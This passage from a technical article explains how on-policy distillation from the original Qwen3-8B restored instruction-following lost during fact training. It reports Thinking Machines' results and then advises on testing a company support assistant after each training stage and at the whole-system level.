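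Thinking Machines then used on-policy distillation to restore that ability:

1. The newly trained model, the student, answers general prompts that have nothing to do with the company.
2. The original Qwen3-8B, the teacher, reads each answer and gives the probability that it would have written each token.
3. Training discourages tokens that the student finds more probable than the teacher does, and encourages those that it finds less probable.

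The penalty for each token is

penalty = log p_student − log p_teacher

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the penalty is 1.79. If both give it 0.6, the penalty is zero. The average penalty over the student's answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with the roles of student and teacher reversed from prompt distillation.

The teacher is an earlier copy of the model, as in Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, but this training takes place after the model has learned the new facts, and it uses answers that the student has just written. It recovered most of the lost ability:

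| Model | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% conversations | 36% | 79% |
| The same, after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Accuracy on company questions rose from 36% to 41% during distillation, although neither the teacher nor the prompts contained anything about the company. The model may have stored some facts but become worse at answering questions, in which case restoring its general behaviour would have helped it produce those facts. Thinking Machines didn't test this explanation, and the gain may also be partly chance.

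Distillation can need much less compute than reinforcement learning because it gives the student feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning usually gives one score for the whole answer. Thinking Machines cites a result from the Qwen team, in which on-policy distillation achieved better mathematics scores than reinforcement learning and used about a tenth of the GPU hours. The method has since spread to larger models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA used more than ten specialised teachers to train its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra.

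Ordinary SFT on a model's own answers may not preserve its ability to follow instructions. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each batch of samples differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so training changes the model a little, and the saved answers no longer match what it would now produce. On-policy distillation avoids this by sampling new answers from the model throughout training and keeping the teacher fixed.

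The experiment is good evidence that behaviour lost during fact training can be recovered with little compute, but weaker evidence for putting company documents into a model's weights. Even the best version got most of the company questions wrong, and Thinking Machines didn't compare it with retrieval. Thinking Machines also provides the training service on which it ran the experiments, so independent tests would be useful.

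An appliance maker that copies the method needs to choose the distillation prompts carefully. The teacher is the original model, which still gives the warranty as two years, so distilling on warranty questions will train the new model away from the correct answer. Distillation will also restore the cold tone if the company has already trained a friendly one. The company should therefore distil on general prompts before training the tone, or use a later copy that already has the friendly tone as the teacher.

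### Tests after each stage

The company should run the same tests after every stage, including tests of material the latest stage didn't cover. For the support assistant, the tests cover the new warranty, held-out facts about other products, general instructions, the word limit and both columns of the paired battery requests.

The company should compare each score with the previous checkpoint's score to see which stage caused a problem, and with the original model's score, using the improved prompt, to see whether training has been worthwhile overall. Without the second comparison, small losses can accumulate unnoticed. If the company allows a drop of up to two points at each stage, five stages could lower the score by ten points without exceeding that limit.

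The company also has to allow for random variation between runs. A drop from 85% to 45% on IFEval is large enough to need no further checking, but the remaining difference between 85% and 83% could disappear in another run.

If a stage fails a test, the developer should return to the checkpoint from before that stage and change the data or settings. Adding a repair stage is reasonable when the model has lost a general ability that an earlier checkpoint still has, because that checkpoint can act as the teacher. A mistake in the preference data is harder to repair this way, because later training may hide the fault on the test questions without removing it elsewhere.

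The last test should cover the complete system, with its prompt, retrieval and filter. For example, a trained assistant may ignore a retrieved document that contradicts what it has learned, so the company should change the warranty term in a test document and see which answer the assistant gives. The company should repeat all the tests when a provider retires the underlying model. The replacement may not have the same faults, so the company should try it with only a prompt and retrieval before training it on the old data.
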